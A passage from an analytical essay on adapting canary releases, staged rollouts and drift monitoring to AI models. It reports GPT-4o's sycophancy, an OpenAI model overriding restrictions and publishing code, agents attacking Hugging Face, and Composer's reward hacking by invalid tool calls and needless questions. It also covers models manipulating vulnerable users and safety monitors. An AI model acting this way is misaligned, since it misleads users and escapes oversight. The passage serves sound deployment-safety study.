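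Approval is also much faster to measure than harm. Judging from the spread of scores in the live-chat experiment, about 150 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a preference for the flattering version. Detecting a rare harm could take hundreds of thousands of replies. A short canary may therefore give a developer convincing evidence that people like a new version, but almost none about whether it harms anyone.

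OpenAI's A/B test was large enough to have exposed the sycophancy if someone had graded its replies for flattery. If the share of advice replies that endorsed an obviously bad plan had risen from 10 to 15 percent, a grader would have needed only about 680 advice replies from each version to detect the increase.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. This addresses the earlier decision to let tests and metrics overrule testers' impressions. In his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison considered that decision the biggest mistake.

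OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase, in which volunteers would give direct feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-up, but they may be more experienced than the average user and less easily swayed by flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better goal, but measuring it takes longer than most canary releases last.

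The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. HH had also done well on daily use, though it is a reasonable measure for a company to track.

### The case for learning from real use

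The update also somewhat supports the claim that drift is correctable. Every test had missed the fault or failed to stop the release, but OpenAI recognised the fault within two days of the full release and had a previous version to restore. Hundreds of millions of users had tried far more situations than its staff could have. The company concluded that its tests won't catch everything, and that real use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

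But the fault was unusually easy to notice because the change was sudden, many people met it at once, and the replies were funny enough to share. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, had been sycophantic too, as its chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged in a post shortly after the April release. He had been getting strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. So the worst of the flattery lasted a few days, but a milder form had been in use for about a month and became the default again. I think this is good evidence that developers can correct a sudden, obvious change, and much weaker evidence that they can correct a gradual one.

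### Whether a small group represents the rest

The fifth assumption behind the software methods is that a small share of users represents everyone else. Random assignment helps a lot because it gives every user the same chance of being in the canary. A canary made up of staff and volunteers lacks this advantage, since they choose to take part and often know what to look for.

Even a random group can contain too few of the people most at risk. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them, and the average rating would barely change even if the new version harmed all seven.

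Netflix has a milder version of this problem when it measures how long a film takes to start after someone presses play. Two versions can have the same average delay while one of them produces more very long delays, and these fall mostly on people with slow connections, who are already more likely to cancel. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole range of delays. A chatbot developer can compare the worst 1 percent of conversations in each group, or deliberately include more vulnerable users in the sample that it grades.

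Canary comparisons should also account for how heavily people use a product. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused them, since lonely people may use it more. Even so, a developer should check a canary's results both per user and per reply, because counting each user once gives little weight to the heaviest users, while counting replies gives them a lot.

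### Habits that change over weeks

A canary that runs for a few hours shows only how people first react to a change. They may enjoy a warmer chatbot at first and tire of it after a few weeks, or start asking it about every decision they make. In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell why. The models changed during that year, but users may also have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started to leave feedback. A control group kept on one version would have helped to separate these explanations.

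Google advises that when a program processes long jobs, the canary should last at least as long as one job. By that standard, an agent that spends six hours on a coding task needs a canary of at least six hours. For someone who talks to a chatbot every evening about their marriage, the equivalent of one job might be several months of conversations.

### When the two groups affect each other

A canary comparison also assumes that the new version affects only the canary. This assumption fails in an example from Google, where the canary's response to a user's first request changes what the user asks next, and the second request goes to the control. Assigning each user to one version for the whole test mostly solves this.

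A canary release can understate a problem when agents on the old and new versions work together. Suppose half of a company's coding agents run a new version that tends to switch off failing tests. The agents on the old version read the same code, see that someone has switched off tests, and start to do it too. If the new version does this in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, and the old version's rate rises from 10 to 16 because of the bad example, the measured difference is 4 instead of 10, so the canary looks safer than it is. Stored notes that both versions read could spread a bad habit in the same way.

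A developer can reduce this by giving all the agents at one company the same version and comparing companies. This requires a much larger sample, because tasks within a company resemble one another. With 200 tasks per company and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the developer needs about 11 times as many tasks as if they were independent. Some contact will remain, since agents at different companies may use the same public code or email each other. Absolute limits provide some protection because they can reveal a problem even when both groups have got worse.

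### Keeping a few users on an old version

A holdback group is a small, randomly chosen set of users who stay on an old version for months while everyone else gets each new release. If that version is the anchor version, the developer can measure everything that has changed since, including changes too small for any single canary to detect.

The chatbot whose rate of misbehaviour rises by 5 percent with each release starts at 10 cases per 100,000 replies. Detecting the first rise, to 10.5, would take about 64 million replies in each group. After 20 releases the rate is 26.5, and distinguishing it from the anchor version's rate takes about 105,000 replies in each group. If users start making riskier requests during those months, the change should affect both groups, so the developer won't mistake it for a change in the model.

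A developer can also use a holdback group to learn how a new version affects people. The developer could compare how often people in each group return after six months, how much time they spend using the product, and whether they say the advice they followed turned out well. The comparison has to include people who stopped using the product. Otherwise, if a new version drove away everyone it upset, the remaining users would make it look better than it was.

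To keep the comparison fair, the developer has to freeze the old version's system prompt, tools and settings along with its weights. Otherwise, changes to them will reach both groups. The developer also has to keep paying for the computers that run the old model. People in the holdback group miss improvements, so the developer should still give them urgent security and safety fixes and record these as exceptions. It can limit the burden by starting a new holdback group every few months and ending the previous one, with enough overlap to compare the two old versions.

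The anchor version can also be flawed. If OpenAI had kept some users on the March version of GPT-4o, it could have measured how much more the April version flattered people. But it would have needed an older anchor version or an absolute standard to discover that the March version already flattered them too much.

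## Staged rollout: widening a release step by step

If a canary release looks good, the developer still has to decide how quickly to give the new version to everyone else. A larger group of users can reveal faults that a small one missed, so many companies use a staged rollout, widening the release step by step. This relies on the sixth assumption behind the software methods, that harm affects only users who have the new version and becomes visible before the next step.

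### Stages, gates and soak periods

A stage is a group of users or machines that get the new version together. A gate is the check the version must pass to reach the next stage. The version can pass this check only after the soak period.

Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes how the company updates Azure, its cloud business:

1. Engineers test the change in a shared environment with artificial traffic.
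2. The change goes to the canary regions. These are complete Azure regions that run some of Microsoft's own services, along with those of a few outside customers whom Microsoft has invited.
3. In the pilot phase, the change reaches a wider variety of hardware, still on a fairly small scale.
4. The change spreads to more and more regions. Azure pairs its regions so that customers can keep a copy of their data in a second one, and the change goes to one region of a pair before the other.

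Microsoft requires soak periods between stages so that each change runs under every kind of load. Office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening, and a fault may affect only one group. The online shop's overnight wait exposed the Hong Kong bug for the same reason. A central policy sets the waits and the measurements that count, so the programmer who made the change can't hurry it through. This is sensible because people tend to think their own changes are harmless. The policy covers configuration changes as well as code.

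A company can also choose its stages by who the users are. Microsoft releases a new version of an online service first to the team that builds the service, then to all its employees, and then to a first group of outside users, typically about ten times as large as the employee group. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes waves of increasing size, each beginning with a single unit that serves as its canary.

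Software usually operates the gates. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes AWS engineer Clare Liguori, who said in 2021 that the release software has usually started rolling back a faulty change before the on-call engineer logs in.

A gate that opens after a fixed time can let a version through before there is enough evidence. Suppose a chatbot writes ten million replies a day. If the first stage covers 1 percent of users for one day, it produces about 100,000 replies. By the standards used in the canary calculations, detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 takes about 158,000 replies. The gate should therefore require a minimum number of replies as well as a minimum wait.

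### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers. Its sensor, the part that watches each computer, runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. New versions of its code went to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other updates contained rules for recognising new kinds of attack, and these went out without stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the rules as configuration data, designed for a quick response to new threats.

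CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. In February 2024, the company released a sensor that could use a new type of rule. The new type defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The first four rules, released in March and April, also had a wildcard there, and they worked.

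At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a real comparison in field 21. A program that checks new rules approved it because the sensor was expected to supply 21 values. The sensor supplied fewer, so it tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, more than eight million devices had crashed. Bringing about 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors back online took ten days.

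CrowdStrike had trusted the release because of the tests in March, the checking program and the success of four earlier rules. But none of those rules had used the faulty part of the code, so their success was no evidence that it worked. An AI developer could make the same mistake by trusting a new edit to a system prompt because the last ten caused no trouble.

A staged rollout would have worked very well here, because the crash came the next time Windows reported the kind of activity that the rule covered, and nobody could mistake it for normal variation. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of the affected machines and stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary and then to successively wider groups, with a soak period after each step. It also lets customers choose when and where to install them.

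Staged rollouts have a drawback when an update is urgent, because delaying a security rule gives attackers more time. Microsoft therefore keeps the ability to send a critical fix to all of Azure at once, though it rarely uses it. AI developers sometimes need the same exception. When OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late at night to reduce its flattery, a five-day staged rollout would have prolonged the harm.

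### How much exposure stages prevent

A fleet-day is equivalent to all users having a version for one day, so 10 percent of users having it for two days is 0.2 fleet-days. Suppose a developer gives a new version to 1 percent of users for one day, 10 percent for two days, 50 percent for two days, and then everyone. Suppose also that the version has a fault from the start, and that the developer withdraws it as soon as someone recognises the fault.

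| Fault recognised after | Fleet-days with stages | Fleet-days without stages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01 | 1 | 99% |
| 3 days | 0.21 | 3 | 93% |
| 5 days | 1.21 | 5 | 76% |
| 14 days | 10.21 | 14 | 27% |
| 30 days | 26.21 | 30 | 13% |

From the fifth day on, the exposure after T days is

0.01 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.50 × 2 + (T − 5) = T − 3.79.

These stages can therefore save at most 3.79 fleet-days, however long the fault lasts. Stages help only when a fault shows before the next step, so they help a great deal with a fault like CrowdStrike's and very little with one that takes a month to recognise.

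The developer could wait longer at each stage. Keeping the version at 1 percent for 14 days amounts to only 0.14 fleet-days of use. But if each of the three limited stages lasts two weeks, the release takes six weeks, and a company that changes its product every few days would have many releases in progress at once. A company that ships new checkpoints every few hours, as Cursor has, can't give each one even a day.

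The table also assumes that the developer recognises the fault equally fast with or without stages. This is reasonable for a crash, but a rare fault takes longer to appear when fewer people have the new version. Suppose a new version of a chatbot causes one disaster per fleet-day on average. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − e^(−fleet-days),

which is 1 percent on the first day and 19 percent by the end of the third. So there is an 81 percent chance that half of all users will get the version before anything has gone wrong.

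If the developer reacts only after 500 people have complained, a staged rollout delays the 500th complaint but doesn't prevent the harm that led to those complaints. It still helps after that point, because fewer people are exposed while the developer investigates.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints of March and April 2026 to three changes:

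| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Line in the system prompt to shorten answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Claude Code has a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality. It made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints Anthropic restored the old default.

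Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning during a task so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete the older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, so that the session would resume faster. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users noticed that it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers reach their usage limits sooner.

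Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product had all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. Anthropic describes this as a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and probably did more prompting in them than in fresh ones. A soak period of a day would have included many people like him, while a canary of less than an hour couldn't have triggered the bug.

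Anthropic's employees were also poor testers because many used a different build, meant for trying out new features. An internal experiment with message handling and a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning both made the bug harder to reproduce. The display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Microsoft's employee stage is useful only if employees have the version that customers will get.

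Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write a lot. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. It had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evals it chose. During a later investigation, it removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did and used a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

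Those weeks of internal testing were in effect a long soak period, but waiting didn't help because none of the evals in use could detect the fault. Employees would hardly have noticed a 3 percent drop in their own work either.

The first two changes were both live for 12 days, from 26 March to 7 April. A user who complained on 8 April, the day after Anthropic restored the old reasoning setting, might still have had the deletion bug. Two users could also accurately describe quite different symptoms.

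InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that the changes were all in the product around the model, not in its weights, so restoring an earlier checkpoint would have fixed nothing. Once Anthropic knew the causes, it could undo each change completely. This is good evidence that developers can correct drift from the harness, although Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes.

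Stages alone would have helped with some changes more than others. Assuming that each change actually reached all users at once, and that a five-day staged schedule wouldn't have altered how long Anthropic took to respond, stages would have cut exposure from 34 to 30.2 fleet-days for the reasoning setting, from 15 to 11.2 for the deletion bug and from 4 to 0.7 for the prompt line. The bigger benefit would probably have been the chance to compare users with and without each change, which could have separated the effects of the reasoning setting from those of the deletion bug while both were live.

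InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, an outside user who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to making edits first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but the changes she reported are consistent with the three causes. Customers who keep their logs can evidently detect a change in an agent's behaviour without seeing the weights or the system prompt.

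Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. More of its staff will use the exact public build. It also promised soak periods, broader evals and gradual rollouts for any change that could make Claude less capable in exchange for another benefit. This last promise depends on someone recognising such a change in advance, and the deletion of old reasoning was meant to improve efficiency without any downside. Microsoft's policy avoids this problem by staging every change, including those that seem harmless.

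### A long-running model that OpenAI had to pause

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company used an internal release to find faults in a new model. OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of employees and monitored what it did. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

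Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes did things OpenAI had told it not to do. In some cases each action looked acceptable by itself, but together they led to a result OpenAI wouldn't have approved. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught these failures. Many safety checks for AI assistants examine one action at a time, and short tests leave little time for a model to keep trying after it meets a restriction.

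OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests, which it calls incident-derived evaluations. These recreate situations like those where the model had misbehaved, with tasks closer in length to real ones. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor follows the whole series of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

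To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a failed attempt to reach other employees' computing resources without a good reason, which an outside reviewer might have rated as more serious. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation exactly. OpenAI then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

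Tests built from past incidents have the same limits as any other regression suite. OpenAI reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures.

This model had not drifted. Its faults appeared when people first gave it long tasks, and OpenAI corrected them with more training and better monitoring instead of rolling the model back. A limited release can therefore also expose misalignment that was present from the start. This narrows the supposed advantage of drift, at least for faults that show up in ordinary work.

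### When effects leave the exposed group

A staged rollout limits harm only if the harm stays with the people who have the new version. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the long-running model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions asked for a contribution to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead.

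OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Six successive record entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the same contest. The model found the contribution and built on it.

The copying did no damage because the method was useful. If the code had contained a security hole, closing the contribution would not have removed it from everyone else's copies. Giving a few employees access to a model adds almost nothing to the count of fleet-days. That count is a fair guide to harm when a chatbot gives its users bad advice, but a poor one when an agent can publish code or access other people's computers.

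In a much worse case the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later. The agents were still in internal testing, so the harm came before the first stage of any release. Even a five-day schedule would have finished before OpenAI found out.

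OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If so, developers should have an agent's safeguards on from the first internal tests rather than waiting for a wider release.

### Restricted access to prevent misuse

A developer may also limit access to a model because it worries about how people would use it, even if the model works as intended. This kind of limit has a different purpose from the first stage of a rollout, though the two can look alike. The September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra involved both.

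OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It therefore limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Forlini reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Members of Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for defensive security work, would get access next.

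To find faults, a developer needs early users who resemble everyone else, but to prevent misuse it must restrict access to people it trusts. Those people differ by design from the ones the restriction is meant to stop. If government security staff use Astra for six months without attacking anyone, the developer learns almost nothing about what criminals would do with it. The restriction remains necessary until the developer has stronger safeguards or defenders have fixed the flaws that attackers could use.

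The ordinary version of Astra, without those functions, reached the public much faster. OpenAI began on 3 September with organisations in the Daybreak programme. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says OpenAI started with businesses so they could address vulnerabilities, which is again a different purpose from looking for faults in the model. By 5 September, OpenAI had opened Astra to all its paid plans in its work and coding products, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026).

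Two days are enough to notice crashes or common misbehaviour, but not a change in users' habits. OpenAI also ordered the rollout by subscription. Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout* quotes Altman apologising for a "messy rollout" and saying that OpenAI would, as usual, start with Pro subscribers. OpenAI gave paying customers an extra reset of their usage limits for every day they waited. A company that compensates customers for each day of delay has a good reason to keep soak periods short.

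Restricted access can still help find some faults. OpenAI plans to watch how Astra performs among the testers and to widen access to the advanced functions once it is satisfied with how they work. Watching the testers' use may reveal whether Astra refuses legitimate security work or takes unauthorised actions, which can happen even when the user is honest. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions as a separate risk from misuse and monitors for them whenever Astra uses tools, including for outside customers. It has to ask people to attack the safeguards to learn whether they also stop criminals.

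## Systems that keep learning between releases

The seventh assumption behind the software methods is that the released version does not change. The online shop's address form met this assumption because the programmer's code ran overnight unchanged. A staged rollout can take days or weeks, and its results mean little if the version changes during that time. A developer that trains a model on users' reactions may replace it before the first stage is over, and a system with memory changes without a new release.

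### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Companies usually train coding models in simulated coding environments, but Cursor also trains its model, Composer, on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), published in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues said the main reason was that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. Simulations have another weakness. Cursor's Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and that it then tries tricks to get a better reward.

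One cycle of live training works like this:

1. **Collect.** Users work with the current checkpoint while software in the editor records how they respond. Each cycle uses billions of tokens.
2. **Score.** Cursor turns the responses into rewards. An edit that the user keeps might count in the model's favour, and an annoyed reply against it.
3. **Update.** Training adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
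4. **Test.** The new checkpoint goes through Cursor's regression suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. **Deploy.** If there are no significant regressions, the new checkpoint replaces the old one in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Then the next cycle starts.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. The speed helps the training because users' responses are most informative about the model that produced them. Training on an older model's conversations would make Cursor more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

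In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. Responses also came 10.3 percent faster. These are useful gains for a model already in use, but Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and none of the three measures would reveal a security hole in code that users kept.

### How Composer cheated

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Composer did this with tool calls, the requests a model sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by sending an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

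Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point and a discarded example scores 0. On a task where Composer has a 30 percent chance of success, a real attempt averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. A broken call is the better choice because the example is discarded and scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Composer could keep raising its reward by asking more, and without a correction it would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

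A habit like this can make a product's statistics look better. Suppose users send 100 requests. Sixty are easy, and users keep 95 percent of the edits. Forty are hard, and users keep half, for a total of 77 edits kept. If the model instead answers every hard request with a question, users keep 57 edits out of 60. The share they keep rises from 77 to 95 percent, although the model does about a quarter less useful work. A developer therefore has to track the number of edits as well as the share that users keep.

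### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so developers can learn about the flaw from their complaints.

Jackson and colleagues are right that simulations don't prevent cheating. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it reported unexpected reward hacking in synthetic training tasks, such as rebuilding a feature deleted from a program. But Cursor's own monitoring exposed the needless questions. The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users really want, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves.

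In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of Meta's chatbot replies would get a Love reaction, a heart that users give to about 0.1 percent of messages. They used the predictions as a reward for training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the Love reward a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent.

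Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The predictor sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. When hearts were weighted too heavily, the model learned to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. User feedback had caused this behavior instead of revealing it as a problem.

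Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied rewards for Ash, their company's mental health chatbot, by simulating how users would respond to replies chosen for different purposes. Choosing replies only to make users agree raised predicted retention (the chance that a user comes back) 95 percent as much as using a careful mix of 26 signals. Rewards based on how users related to the chatbot also reduced signs of distress, but apparently because the simulated users wrote less about themselves. A developer looking only at predicted retention and signs of distress would have thought the chatbot was helping people more.

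The mix of 26 signals avoided most of these side effects, and a version trained with it improved retention among real users. So a better reward can help a lot, but Zhu and colleagues needed simulations and many separate measurements to find one.

Cheating is harder to notice when it affects few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes experiments with simulated users in which models could learn to identify the 2 percent who were open to manipulation. The models manipulated those users and behaved well with everyone else, so average ratings and most complaints would have given little warning.

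Sharma and colleagues found that conversations got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when Claude seemed to have actually distorted the user's value judgements or actions. Conversations in which it seemed to have left the user with false beliefs got more than average, presumably because people don't know when their beliefs are false.

Cursor's claim is therefore most convincing when users soon find out whether an answer was good. Coding is a favourable case, since users notice a crash within minutes. But a security hole may go unnoticed for years, and a model could learn to write insecure code that users accept. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should make poor work easier to notice, but it won't help with faults that users can't see in the finished result.

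### How small losses add up

Cursor hasn't published how large a loss it would accept from one checkpoint to the next, so suppose the limit is 0.5 points on a 100-point suite. This tolerance is invented. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release 33 in a week, and if each one used the full allowance, the total loss would be

33 × 0.5 = 16.5 points.

A model that began the week at 80 would end it at 63.5 without ever failing a test.

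This happens only if the score falls every time. If gains and losses were random, with a typical change of 0.25 points, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical change over the week would be about 0.25 × √33 = 1.4 points. The danger comes from a reward that keeps pushing in the same direction, as Composer's did when it favoured questions over edits.

A gate that compares each checkpoint with a fixed anchor version would stop the decline much sooner. If the gate rejects any checkpoint that scores more than 2 points below the anchor, the fifth one fails, about 25 hours after the decline began.

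Drug regulators have a similar problem, known as bio-creep. If each new drug can be slightly worse than the last, a series of approvals can lead to a drug much worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical software that tells sick patients from healthy ones. They measured the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that the software classified correctly, and an update could be slightly worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

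In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. In another, they improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the last approved version's accuracy, which was nearly the same for sick and healthy patients.

| Each update compared with | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.79 | 0.70 |
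| The last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| The first version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The gate that compared each proposal with the last approved version allowed bio-creep when proposals got steadily worse. Comparing proposals with the first version worked well in that case but poorly when proposals had improved at first. After that improvement, a new version could be much worse than the current one and still beat the first, so the gate based on the first version approved about 42 updates, while the gate based on the last approved version approved about three.

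A developer should therefore move the anchor up when a new version is clearly better, and never move it down. Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both simulations, but Cursor could produce more than 1,700 checkpoints a year. Comparing each update with the original and with the best version so far on each measure would be more practical.

Stricter gates can also delay real improvements. This happened when Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose every proposal was much better than the last approved version. The strict gates stopped working when the ranking of the versions kept changing over time. A chatbot's users change what they ask, so its developer would occasionally have to run the anchor version on recent requests to check whether its ranking has changed.

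### The cumulative-sum test

A checkpoint that is live for five hours may not produce enough data to reveal a small rise in a rare fault. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence across checkpoints:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k).

Here x(t) is the number of flags on day t, m is the normal daily number, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the rise that the developer wants to detect. The developer investigates when S goes above a limit, h.

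Suppose a grader reads 100,000 replies a day and normally flags 10 of them. The developer wants to notice a rise to 12, so m is 10 and k is 1. Each day the developer adds the number of flags to the running total and subtracts 11. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. These could be the first six days after the rise:

| Day | Flags | Flags minus 11 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | +2 | 2 |
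| 2 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | +1 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | +4 | 7 |

None of these days looks unusual by itself, since a normal day can easily have 15 flags. But S grows by about 1 a day while the true rate is 12, and tends to shrink back to zero while the rate is 10. With h set at 20, the alarm would come after about 18 days on average, and a false alarm would occur a little less than once a year.

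Eighteen days amounts to 1.8 million replies, while the canary comparison needed 4.3 million in each group to detect the same rise. The cumulative-sum test needs fewer because it treats the normal rate as known. Measuring that rate to within about 5 percent takes around 400 flags, or 4 million replies, so the developer first needs a long record from an anchor version. The developer also has to keep m fixed. If someone resets it each week to the previous week's average, a slow rise will become the new normal and the alarm may never sound.

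The test is much slower to detect rises smaller than the allowance. With these settings, a rise from 10 to 10.5 would take roughly four months to trigger the alarm. The test also doesn't separate a change in the model from a change in what users ask, but a holdback group can help with that if the developer adds up the difference between the two groups' flags.

During those 18 days Cursor could have released 86 checkpoints. The last day on which S was zero roughly shows when the rise began. The developer can then test the checkpoint in the middle of the suspect period, see which half contains the change, and repeat. Seven tests would be enough to search all 86, as long as each test is large enough to be reliable.

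Gradual change can make drift easier to correct because it gives the developer time to collect evidence and many saved versions to search. But the developer only benefits if someone is already measuring the behaviour that changes.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors in 2025 and 2026, while nobody was measuring the habit.

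OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so the company started to check for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Both words were still rare, so OpenAI wasn't very worried.

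With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much larger increase in mentions of goblins. This time OpenAI found the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions. A Nerdy reply was about 78 times as likely to mention goblins as any other reply, assuming each reply had at most one mention.

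To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies with and without creature words that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward designed for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the replies with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

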